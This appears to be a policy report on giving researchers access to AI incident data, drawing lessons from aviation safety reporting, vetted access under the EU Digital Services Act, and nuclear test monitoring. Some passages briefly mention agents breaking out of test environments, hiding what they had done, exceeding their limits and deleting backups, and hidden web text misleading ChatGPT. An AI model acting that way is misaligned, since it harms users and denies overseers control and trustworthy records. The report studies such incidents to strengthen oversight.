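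A fall in safety reports is hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a reporting programme for 292 member organisations. Its monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and regulatory violations fell from six to none, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). Safer flying could explain both declines, but so could the end of winter weather and holiday traffic, or lower participation. The trade publication AIN (2025) suggested that lower participation might be the more likely cause, because reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had stayed high at about 11,000 a month. This is weak evidence because airlines supply most ASRS reports, and reporting by charter operators may have followed a different trend.

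A second source of data can help a researcher estimate the total number of errors. Suppose radar independently catches 40 of South's 200 errors in the first year, and crews reported six of those 40. The researcher can infer that crews report about 15% of errors, so 30 reports imply roughly 200 errors. METR used similar logic when it checked how many messages on the agents' board it could trace to a transcript. The estimate is reliable only if crews are as likely to report errors that radar missed as errors that it caught. But a pilot who knows a controller saw the mistake has more reason to seek the waiver, which would make the estimated reporting rate too high and the estimated number of errors too low.

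The method also requires matching each report to an event, usually by date and flight number, which de-identification removes. Anyone who wants such an estimate for AI incidents will have to match the records before de-identifying them.

NASA also surveyed pilots about incidents they had experienced. A survey based on a random sample does not depend on who volunteers, and the National Academies explain that such a sample gives a proper basis for statistical conclusions. But Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported that a review had concluded NASA's data should not be used to measure rates or trends. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, judged the project more favorably in *Aviation Safety*, calling it a successful proof of concept that would need revision before anyone repeated it.

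NASA also handled access to the survey badly, which shows that a neutral agency can become protective of the industry whose data it holds. In 2007 it refused to give the data to the Associated Press, partly because publication might reduce public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. It released an edited version only after Congress objected.

### Does confidentiality make people report more?

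In its 2025 filing, NASA claims that removing the protections would cause "a significant loss of safety data", but gives no figures. It cites 640 public comments, which were overwhelmingly favourable, but people who comment on a reporting programme probably value it more than most.

The growth of ASRS is not much better evidence. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. The FAA promised its protections from the start, so those protections alone cannot explain the increase. Airlines now forward reports electronically, which probably explains much of it.

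*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. It cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though what people expect to do may differ from what they do. It also cites evidence that fear of exposure persists even in fully anonymous systems.

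NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for rail workers, which uses nearly the same forms as ASRS and gives the same assurance of confidentiality. NASA expects only about 4,000 rail reports a year. Wei and Heim report that 23 of 800 US railway companies had joined, and that some later withdrew because they thought the programme ineffective. Pilots can file with ASRS without their airline's approval, but rail workers are protected only if their employer has an agreement with the regulator.

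The comparison is rough because the two workforces differ in size and the 23 companies may include some of the largest. Still, most companies did not join the rail programme, even though it offered confidentiality and a trusted operator. A voluntary AI scheme that needs developers' consent could easily have low participation too.

### Closed flight data and compulsory reports

Airlines also hold recordings of each airliner's speed, height and control settings throughout every flight, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Since 2007 US airlines have pooled these recordings, along with their crews' reports, in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. MITRE, which also runs the confidential site for AI incidents, holds the pool as a trusted third party. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches with the average for all members,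 but it cannot see a competitor's rate. The FAA receives de-identified, combined results and has agreed not to use them for enforcement.

Because the pool covers routine flights as well as those where something went wrong, its analysts can calculate rates that ASRS cannot provide, but independent researchers have no general access to it. A public FAA website with the same name offers ASRS reports but not the airlines' confidential recordings.

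Good data do not guarantee that insiders will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then counted more than 15,000 earlier occasions, over about three years, when helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. Much of the evidence of this danger was in records the authorities already had. Outside researchers with access to those records might have missed the pattern too, but they would have had a chance to notice it.

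Since November 2015, European Union Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other workers to report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours. They usually tell their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. Anyone may report other events. National databases must leave out names and addresses, and employers may not punish staff for reporting. Countries may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they discovered only through a report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

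The national reports go into a central European repository that the public cannot search. The regulation allows universities and laboratories engaged in aviation safety research, among others, to request information from it. An official assesses each request, and researchers must keep what they receive confidential. This system is much less open than ASRS, but it gives researchers a legal route to incident data, which the EU AI Act does not.

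Mandatory reporting would narrow the gap between Airlines North and South, but crews would still have to notice an error and admit it. The pilots in Greece who showed fear of blame in interviews presumably worked under this regulation. Mandatory reporting also gives companies a reason to look for exceptions. Wei and Heim describe US states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, where companies did not report these breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

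### Who would receive AI incident reports

Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because the threat of punishment discourages candid reporting. Proposals for AI incident reporting therefore differ mainly in who receives the reports and what the recipient may do with them.

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, propose a voluntary reporting hub. They would place it at NIST, which sets standards but does not enforce them, much as NASA runs ASRS without regulating airlines. Companies, researchers and the public could all file reports, and could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Access to the data would be graded:

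- Government agencies alone could see sensitive technical details of AI systems.
- The public would see less detailed information.
- Contributors could get earlier or fuller access, provided they let other contributors see a redacted version of their own reports.

A university that reported an incident it had found would seem to qualify as a contributor, though the memo does not settle this. If it did qualify, the hub could be unusually open to researchers. The memo estimates that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year, several times what NASA pays to process ASRS reports.

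The memo would let hub staff share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, though staff would also take steps to limit retribution against companies that had come forward. This departs from the aviation model, in which the FAA is not allowed to learn who filed an ASRS report. A company's lawyers would probably advise against filing until the hub had a similar barrier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argued for the hub again. Companies can now send NIST voluntary reports under the federal practices of October 2026, but those practices include no graded access for outsiders.

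*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining compulsory reports of certain incidents with voluntary reports and reports from journalists and the public. Voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the paper. Under the proposal, all reports would share a minimum set of fields, a large improvement for researchers who now have to merge databases with six fields in common. Overlapping channels would also allow the matching test that radar made possible in the airline example. The main recommendations do not specify who outside government could read full reports.

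*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes differential disclosure, in which access depends on the type of information. Governments would receive everything. Other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks, harms and safeguards, but not on how a company develops its models. Only governments would receive details of training compute. An independent expert could learn, for example, that an agent had deleted a customer's backups and which safeguards had failed, but without seeing the training methods would struggle to check whether training had rewarded the agent for clearing space quickly.

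Developers would receive nothing unless they contributed, which gives companies a reason to join. Experts would have to show that they could protect sensitive material, and would advise governments and developers on it. The proposal sets no terms on which the experts could publish, so their position would resemble that of the EU's scientific panel. It also recommends safe harbours from liability, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. The lead author did this work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to report.

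GovAI's September 2026 brief puts more weight on finding causes. It recommends independent investigations, data preservation, trials of safe harbours, and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did what. It would also require developers to plan how to fix failures and have someone check that they had done so. Its call to include near misses has good support from other fields. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A law that required reports only after injuries would miss most of the incidents that safety researchers could study.

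A body that investigates AI incidents could be modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate anyone, and Wei and Heim think this has made companies more willing to take part. It normally publishes the factual evidence in a public docket, so researchers can test its conclusions. It may release a transcript of relevant cockpit conversation but not the recording, which keeps some of the most private material closed. US law also bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. Its value to researchers would depend heavily on whether it had to publish evidence or only findings.

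AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI exchange information under an agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement's scope as narrow and the details of its use as unclear. The agreement may offer the quickest way to warn a competitor about a working attack. But independent researchers cannot see what companies share or how often they share it, so a warning could stay within a small group of companies, much as United's 1974 warning stayed inside United.

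The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who receives reports | What it protects | What independent researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting hub at NIST | NIST staff, who may share with other agencies | Reporter's identity and technical details | Less detailed data; perhaps more if they contribute |
| Hybrid framework | An independent outside body, such as a government agency | Depends on the rules for each sector | Comparable data and investigation findings, if published |
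| Differential disclosure | Governments; in part, developers and chosen experts | Trade secrets; developer's name, except from governments | Access for chosen experts, with no stated right to publish |
| GovAI's recommendations | Existing regulators and independent investigators | Candid early reports, through pilot safe harbours | Findings, if published; no separate right of access |
| Frontier Model Forum | Participating companies | Security-sensitive information | Nothing |

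Other proposals are also designed to inform governments or companies. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes compulsory reporting to counter threats to national security. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urges the UK government to set up a reporting process so that it does not first learn of new harms from the news. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders what the field needed most. Better sharing of incidents and threat information ranked second in importance, but this meant sharing among AI labs, industry and government. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

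### Many pilots, few developers

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation but accepts that AI differs from aviation in important respects. For researchers, the most important difference may be the number of possible reporters. ASRS can hide a pilot's identity because so many others could have written her report. Without her name, airline and date, an account of a Boeing 737 that climbed 300 feet too high could come from thousands of people. An account of an unreleased model that used an internal software store as a message board points to OpenAI, even if the recipient removes the company's name. Kolt and colleagues admit that the tests described in a report may reveal the developer. Removing those details as well would protect the company's identity but lose the finding, which is the same problem researchers have with California's small tables.

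Pilots also fly similar aircraft, so one airline can easily use what another learns. NASA once searched its database on the FAA's behalf for reports of problems with the 737's automatic slats, the movable surfaces on the front of the wing. The results could matter to every airline that flies the 737. AI developers, however, train distinctive models in ways they keep secret, and the cause of a problem in one model may be absent from another. Even so, agents from several developers have broken out of test environments or tried to hide what they had done, so the difference is easy to exaggerate.

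The comparison with aviation works better for the businesses that use AI models than for the companies that develop them. Thousands of firms run agents on a few widely sold models, much as airlines fly a few types of aircraft. An engineer at one of these firms could report to a neutral body that an agent had deleted backups. That body could remove the names of the engineer, the firm and the customer but keep the exact model version, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has kept the aircraft type since 1995. The model's developer would remain identifiable, as Boeing is from the aircraft type. Researchers could then look for failures that recur across many firms, but they could not calculate failure rates without data on use.

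These engineers would need a different incentive from the one pilots have. They have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so a waiver like the FAA's would offer them little. They are more likely to fear their employer, a lawsuit or a breach of contract, so protection against retaliation and permission to report despite a confidentiality agreement would probably matter more. Wei and Heim point out that labour unions help run one of the FAA's other voluntary reporting programmes, and that the AI industry has almost no unions.

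The FAA's waiver would suit developers even less. It excludes anyone found in violation within the previous five years, which a pilot can reasonably hope to avoid, but a company that runs millions of agents might lose its protection within months. The waiver also requires that a mistake be inadvertent, and it is unclear how that would apply when an agent knowingly exceeded its limits although nobody at the company wanted it to. A safe harbour for developers would therefore need its own terms. It could waive regulatory penalties for near misses that a company reports promptly and in full, and exclude events that harmed someone, as the FAA excludes accidents. This would encourage the company to file the March report about the folder that an agent almost deleted, without protecting it from the consequences of losing the backups in June.

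De-identifying reports of incidents inside a developer would protect the company too little to justify the information lost, because readers might still guess who had filed them. The recipient would do better to keep the full record, including the company's name, and let approved researchers read it in a secure research environment. Limits on how regulators and courts could use the report would then protect the company.

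## Vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU already compels some online platforms and search engines to open confidential records to approved researchers, though these records are not incident reports. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a public authority vets the researchers and then orders the company to supply the data. The company can object to the terms but cannot refuse outright. Researchers could first apply in October 2025, and nearly a year later the authorities had apparently approved no applications.

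Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Since 2023, they have been able to ask a service directly for bulk access to data that anyone can see on its pages, such as public posts. The second route, vetted access, covers data that only the company can see, such as which posts the service showed to a particular user or the results of a new feature's trial. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the detailed rules for vetted access.

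### ChatGPT as a search engine

The law's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* calls ChatGPT the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function.

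It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagreed, researchers could request data on how ChatGPT chooses its sources, but perhaps not on what it tells a distressed teenager in a conversation without a web search.

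Researchers can also ask for data on AI features inside services that were already on the list. In the first week of the new rules, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch requested data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary.

### One application, from question to publication

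Suppose the Belgian research group, having failed to get incident reports from the AI Office, seeks data from OpenAI instead. It wants to know how often, before the French presidential election of April 2027, text hidden in web pages misled ChatGPT about voting. It asks for 20,000 transcripts of election searches, each with the user's question, the pages ChatGPT opened, its written reasoning and its answer. The subject is eligible because vetted research must concern systemic risks in the EU or how well a company reduces them, and the law lists harm to elections as such a risk.

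OpenAI's EU business is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision. It is Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that helps supervise the DSA. The group can apply to it directly or through the Belgian coordinator, which would make a first assessment and forward the application. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the Irish regulator reads applications only in English or Irish.

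Each member of the group must prove that they belong to a university or other research organisation, for instance with an employment contract, and declare that they have no commercial interests relevant to the project. The group must also list its funders and the amount and duration of each grant, including grants still under evaluation. It would presumably also have to list free use of an AI company's models, such as METR accepted from OpenAI.

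Because the transcripts contain personal data, the group needs a legal basis under the EU's data protection law and evidence that it has assessed the risks to users. It must describe who may open the files, how it will secure them and when it will destroy them. It must also justify asking for 20,000 transcripts rather than 2,000, and explain why public sources are not enough. The group's own queries to ChatGPT would not show how often real users encountered the hidden text.

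It is hard for researchers to describe data they have never seen. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the catalogues need not be complete. Tech Policy Press explains that researchers may request unlisted items, though they may not know what those items are. The delegated act gives examples of eligible data, including individual users' exposure to content and the results of product tests. Transcripts of AI searches are not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive.

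If the Irish regulator approves, it sends OpenAI a reasoned request that sets the dates and the form of access. It also publishes a summary, from which other researchers can learn what data exist. OpenAI can then ask for changes by claiming either that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it does, it must propose an alternative, and might offer summaries in place of ChatGPT's written reasoning.

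The regulator must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned form of access already prevents it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to tighten the conditions but do not automatically justify refusal. The regulator would therefore be more likely to move the reasoning to a locked system than to withhold it. A claim that the data do not exist is harder to deal with because, as Tech Policy Press points out, the regulator and researchers have little opportunity to verify it.

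If OpenAI rejects the outcome, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may refuse to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The group can take part only if the regulator invites it. OpenAI can also go to court at any time.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| OpenAI asks for changes | 15 days |
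| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

If every step takes the full time allowed, the group waits nearly eight months, not counting public holidays, extensions or lawsuits. Data for a study of the April election might therefore arrive the following winter.

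The data may go to the university's own computers or into a secure research environment run by either OpenAI or a third party. OpenAI must supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. It may not restrict the group's use of standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request includes that restriction. The group must publish its results free of charge within a reasonable period after finishing the research.

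The DSA gives OpenAI no right to approve the paper, whereas METR accepted a publication review. A confidentiality agreement may still limit what the group can quote. Vetted researchers also choose their own question, within the law's limits, and must publish their findings, so they come close to being independent in the strict sense. However, the regulator must end their access if it finds that they no longer meet the conditions.

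### The Five Safes

Statistical offices have long let researchers use confidential tax, health and census records. Many organise this access around the Five Safes, a framework that staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s. The table applies the framework to the ChatGPT study.

| | What the office must establish | In the ChatGPT study |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | The research has a lawful purpose and a public benefit | Measuring false voting advice qualifies; collecting material to train a rival chatbot does not |
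| Safe people | The researchers are competent and will keep the rules | Only named members get in, after training in data protection and with their university answerable for them |
| Safe settings | The place where they work makes misuse difficult | A locked system without internet access records every file they open, and any AI model that helps to read the transcripts runs inside it |
| Safe data | The records contain no more detail than the research needs | Election searches only, without account names, addresses or exact times |
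| Safe outputs | The results reveal nothing confidential | Trained staff check every table, chart and quotation before it leaves |

An office can make up for weakness under one heading by being stricter under another. Transcripts are weak on safe data because software that searches users' questions for personal details will miss some, so the setting and the output check have to provide most of the protection.

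Output checkers mostly handle tables and statistical models. As in the California example, they often set a minimum for published counts, such as ten people. If the group found that hidden text had changed 412 of the 20,000 answers, or 2.1%, the checker would release the figure. If a breakdown by town showed two such answers in Arras, the checker would ask the group to merge Arras with the surrounding area.

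A quotation fails this rule at once, because it comes from a single record. A checker who applied the rule strictly would refuse every excerpt, and readers would have no means of judging how the group had interpreted the transcripts. A checker with separate rules for text could do better. Take this fictitious line of ChatGPT's reasoning:

> Marie L. in Arras has lost her voter card. This page says nobody can vote without one, so I will tell her to stay at home.

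The advice is wrong, since French voters can use other identification. The checker would first remove the name and the town, then consider whether the remaining facts could still identify someone. Many people lose a voter card, so that detail can stay, whereas a rare illness would have to go. Next the checker would search the web for the remaining words. If they led to the page with the hidden text, publication would hand readers a working attack, so the group might have to wait until OpenAI had fixed the flaw. The checker would also look for OpenAI's secrets, such as internal instructions to the model. The released version might read:

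> [The user] has lost [a] voter card. This page says nobody can vote without one, so I will tell [the user] to stay at home.

Readers can still see that the model repeated a false claim without checking it. The brackets show where the group changed the text.

The delegated act covers most of what the Five Safes cover, but it sets no rules for checking outputs. It requires the operator of a secure research environment to limit access, keep logs and provide enough computing power. EU law also defines such an environment as one whose operator can supervise the download and export of data. If OpenAI ran the environment, it could therefore decide which quotations left it, and might gain something close to a power to review publications, which the DSA does not give it. The regulator could prevent this by choosing a third party to run the environment, or by stating in the reasoned request that the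 operator may withhold results only to protect confidential information.

Some third parties already have experience managing researchers' access to data. France's statistical secrecy committee handles nearly 750 requests a year and provides access to 579 sources of government data, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, a report on a conference in November 2026. The committee is now considering broader permissions, with continuous checks on how researchers use the data. Such permissions would suit exploratory work on transcripts, because researchers can't list every analysis in advance.

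### Experience in the first year

The first applicants found the paperwork harder than they had expected. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two team members had already taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, close to the 80-day limit, because it failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not shown enough independence from commercial interests or adequate security for the data.

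By 19 May 2026 the national coordinators had received 49 applications, mainly for social media data but some concerning AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In a conference talk on 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that none of the applications for non-public data had yet succeeded, according to Bruns's blog summary, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

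Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine had given a conflicting account, writing that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google. AlgorithmWatch's announcement describes only a request. Bruns's notes are second-hand, but they are later and explicit, so Vermeulen and Lemoine were probably referring to the request. Either way, nobody can calculate a meaningful approval rate while most applications are still under review.

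Bruns reports that Weller complained about the effort involved. Coordinators ask several rounds of questions before they consider approval, and researchers comparing platforms must apply separately for each one. The data catalogues are still superficial. Some of the early caution may be reasonable, since the first decisions will guide later ones and companies can challenge them in court. But a small institute could easily spend a year on an application and have nothing to publish.

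The Commission has enforced the older duty to share public data. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, stress that the case did not involve internal data. X withheld from researchers roughly the same data that any customer could buy for $5,000 a month.

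Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies* that a collection of researchers' correspondence with platforms includes no case in which X granted an applicant direct access. X either rejected the applicants or kept sending them questions. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promises to let eligible researchers collect public data automatically, process applications faster and provide free access through its data interface. Samuel doubts that the promises will last and notes that the public knows little about how the new vetting will work.

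According to another post on Bruns's Snurblog, X rejected about three quarters of such requests, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Both have the same legal duty, so much of the difference probably comes from the companies. Under vetted access, a central authority makes the decision, which should lead to more even treatment of researchers, though it has not yet granted any of them access.

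### Limits of the model for AI oversight

The DSA lets vetted researchers request data that designated companies hold, but not reports that the AI Office or other overseers have received, which the AI Act keeps confidential. The Belgian group could ask OpenAI for the company's copy of an incident report about ChatGPT's search function, but OpenAI would almost certainly object. According to Tech Policy Press, it is unclear whether vetted access extends even to internal policy documents.

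Because the companies also produce the data, researchers cannot easily tell whether a set is complete. Alliancy reports that Victor Alamercery, who represented the Commission at the November conference, acknowledged the problem and recommended comparing several sources. For social media, researchers can use advertising archives, court documents and a public database of more than 45 billion moderation decisions. A study of agent transcripts would also need a second record, such as the agents' message board that METR had.

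Vetted researchers can also study only a narrow range of questions. They may work anywhere in the world, as *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains, but they must study risks in the EU. A Californian team could examine ChatGPT's effect on a French election but not on a Californian one. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify, because agents in an internal hacking test were not part of a search service. The size of a training run would be even harder to connect to a risk in the EU. An agent that deletes backups at a few thousand firms may never come under the law, because its developer could have far fewer than 45 million users.

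Platform data and incident reports also differ in whom a leak would expose. A leak of platform data usually puts users most at risk, and because each is one among millions, removing names and publishing totals protects them fairly well. An incident report mainly exposes the company that filed it, and de-identification can rarely hide which company that is.

ChatGPT also generates transcripts whether or not outsiders will read them. OpenAI could keep fewer, but it needs many of them to run and improve the product. An incident report, by contrast, exists only if someone decides an event is worth reporting, and that person also chooses how frankly to describe it. So even if vetted access to platform data eventually works well, its success will provide little evidence on whether companies would report incidents less candidly once researchers could read the reports.

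## Nuclear test monitoring data and civilian science

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get records that companies hold. For data an overseer collects itself, the main precedent is the sensor network that detects nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Scientists can get its recordings free under a contract, and there is no public sign that this has helped anyone hide a test. The comparison is limited because most AI compute data describe a company's business rather than the Earth.

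### Four kinds of sensor

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and 187 states have signed it, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, according to a statement by CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna. CTBTO already runs the treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) provisionally. The station numbers below come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

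| Sensor | What it records | Stations planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

The first three kinds show where and when something released energy. Only a radionuclide station can show that the source was nuclear, but its evidence takes longer to arrive. After North Korea's test in February 2013, member states had the first data within hours, but radioactive xenon from the explosion reached a station in Japan only weeks later (Oleson, *Beyond the bomb*, 2015).

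All the readings go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there looks for signals at several stations that could have come from one source, and analysts then correct the results and send member states a bulletin of events. In 2015 they reviewed roughly 100 to 300 new events on a typical day. They also screen out events that look natural, but Randy Bell, the centre's director at the time, told Oleson, "We don't decide whether an event is nuclear or non-nuclear in nature."

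Each state makes that judgment for itself. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that the data belong to the member states and that every signatory has a right to all of them. A small country can therefore examine an accusation against its neighbour without relying on a larger country's intelligence service.

### How the 2004 tsunami changed the policy

States at first disagreed about whether anyone should use the data for other purposes. Bell recalled a concern that the recordings existed only for test monitoring. On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. IMS sensors had detected the earthquake, but the CTBTO had no arrangement for passing the data on, according to *Verification and Monitoring* (2023), a tutorial by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

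Nobody can say how many lives faster data would have saved, since a warning also has to reach people on the beach. But the disaster made it very hard to defend using the data only for test monitoring. Member states soon agreed that some civilian sharing was justified, and CTBTO began working with tsunami warning centres. In 2025, Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign a tsunami warning agreement.

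Warning centres need a few kinds of data within minutes, always for the same purpose. Researchers need old recordings as well as new ones, and they ask questions nobody has planned for. According to the conference poster *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science*, CTBTO handles their requests separately through its virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), which serves scientists from many disciplines and countries.

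### What a researcher has to sign

Suppose a marine biologist wants two years of recordings from the hydroacoustic station at the Crozet Islands to follow whales by their songs. She cannot easily apply on her own, because CTBTO's *vDec* page says the programme is generally open to organisations rather than individuals. A May 2025 version of the page was addressed to scientists and researchers, but it already asked scientific organisations to submit the proposals.

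The biologist's university fills in a web form and sends a description of the project. CTBTO tells applicants to allow two to four weeks for a response. If it considers the project scientifically viable, everyone taking part and the person legally responsible at the university sign a confidentiality contract. The contract can name at most three people who may request data, and CTBTO asks for their nationalities. The biologist pays nothing. She receives only the recordings her study needs, and she may not pass them on or publish them in raw form.

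The contract follows CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, a policy that member states approved for organisations helping to develop the monitoring system. It requires her to send CTBTO a copy of any paper or presentation in advance. If CTBTO does not object within five working days, she may publish, with a disclaimer that the views are hers. Her access ends with the contract.

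This is a much lighter publication review than the one METR accepted from OpenAI. CTBTO checks only that the paper is limited to "the reflection of scientific achievements", and its silence counts as approval. That phrase is vague enough that, although a paper on whale migration clearly qualifies, CTBTO could use it to object to one that accuses a state of testing. The policy also withholds two kinds of material closely tied to treaty compliance: products that the data centre prepares for specific verification cases, and bulletins that apply its screening criteria. The policy doesn't explain why, but a published list of events that had not been screened out might look like a list of suspects. CTBTO has good reason to avoid that, since the states are responsible for judging compliance.

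The ban on publishing raw data also makes results harder to check. Another biologist who doubts the whale study needs her own contract to repeat it.

In December 2025, 28 contracts were active, with 60 users in 13 countries. That is few for an archive that covers about 30 years and the whole planet, though the count leaves out scientists at national data centres, who get the data through their governments. The paperwork may put some researchers off, and many seismologists can find what they need in open networks. Lack of interest is probably not the main reason for the low numbers, since more than 2,100 people took part in CTBTO's science conference in 2025.

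### Whales, meteors and better detectors

The monitoring data have also been useful outside marine biology. In February 2013, 17 infrasound stations detected the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, which helped scientists determine its size. The sound circled the planet several times, and stations in Alaska recorded three passes. Radionuclide stations have measured rises in caesium-137 when forest fires released caesium that trees had absorbed after the Chernobyl accident. Analysts looking for nuclear tests need to know this because nuclear explosions also produce caesium-137.

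Bell expected this kind of benefit. A better method that a biologist develops for finding whale calls in what CTBTO regards as noise might also detect a faint explosion. But research on detection itself has had the most direct effect on verification.

The data centre's standard seismic detector compares the average strength of the signal over a short period with the average over a longer one. It reports an arrival when the ratio passes a set threshold. Because the method ignores the shape of the signal, background noise can easily hide a weak event. Waveform cross-correlation uses the shape. Seismologists take the recording of a known event as a template, slide it along a new recording, and calculate at each position

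C = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²).

Here the x values are successive measurements in the template and the y values are those in the new recording, each measured relative to the average of its own signal. C is 1 if the two signals have exactly the same shape, even when one is a hundred times weaker, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that cross-correlation can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. In earlier experiments, analysts at the data centre reviewed candidate events found by cross-correlation and accepted enough to add 50% to 70% to the official bulletin, all meeting the centre's own criteria. The centre still leaves such events out of the bulletin because it has no procedure for adding them routinely.

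Cross-correlation needs a template from a known event near the new one. For a station in the same region, the two events must be within a few kilometres of each other, so the method works best at old test sites and worst where nobody has tested before. Kitov had also written an earlier paper on the method with Lassina Zerbo, a former head of the CTBTO, so he is not a typical outsider.

A second method, NET-VISA, has gone further into daily use. Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, first developed it to calculate which set of events would best explain the signals at all the stations together. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved it to produce the draft list of events that the data centre's analysts start from. CTBTO's own experts had to test the method at length before the organization could adopt it, but they would have had far fewer methods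 to test if academics had never worked with the data.

### Checking a test without the official data

Outside researchers can study a large explosion without the CTBTO's permission. Universities and national agencies run thousands of seismometers, and many put their recordings online within minutes. A seismologist can locate the source by comparing when the first waves reached different stations. Depth helps distinguish earthquakes from explosions, because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill to place a bomb. Explosions also tend to produce compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, that are strong relative to their shear waves, which move it sideways.

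Many instruments outside the IMS recorded North Korea's tests. Academics and think tanks published analyses of them before CTBTO could brief its members.

The same approach can show that a suspicious event was probably not a nuclear test. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to China's old test site at Lop Nor. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that its waveforms resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

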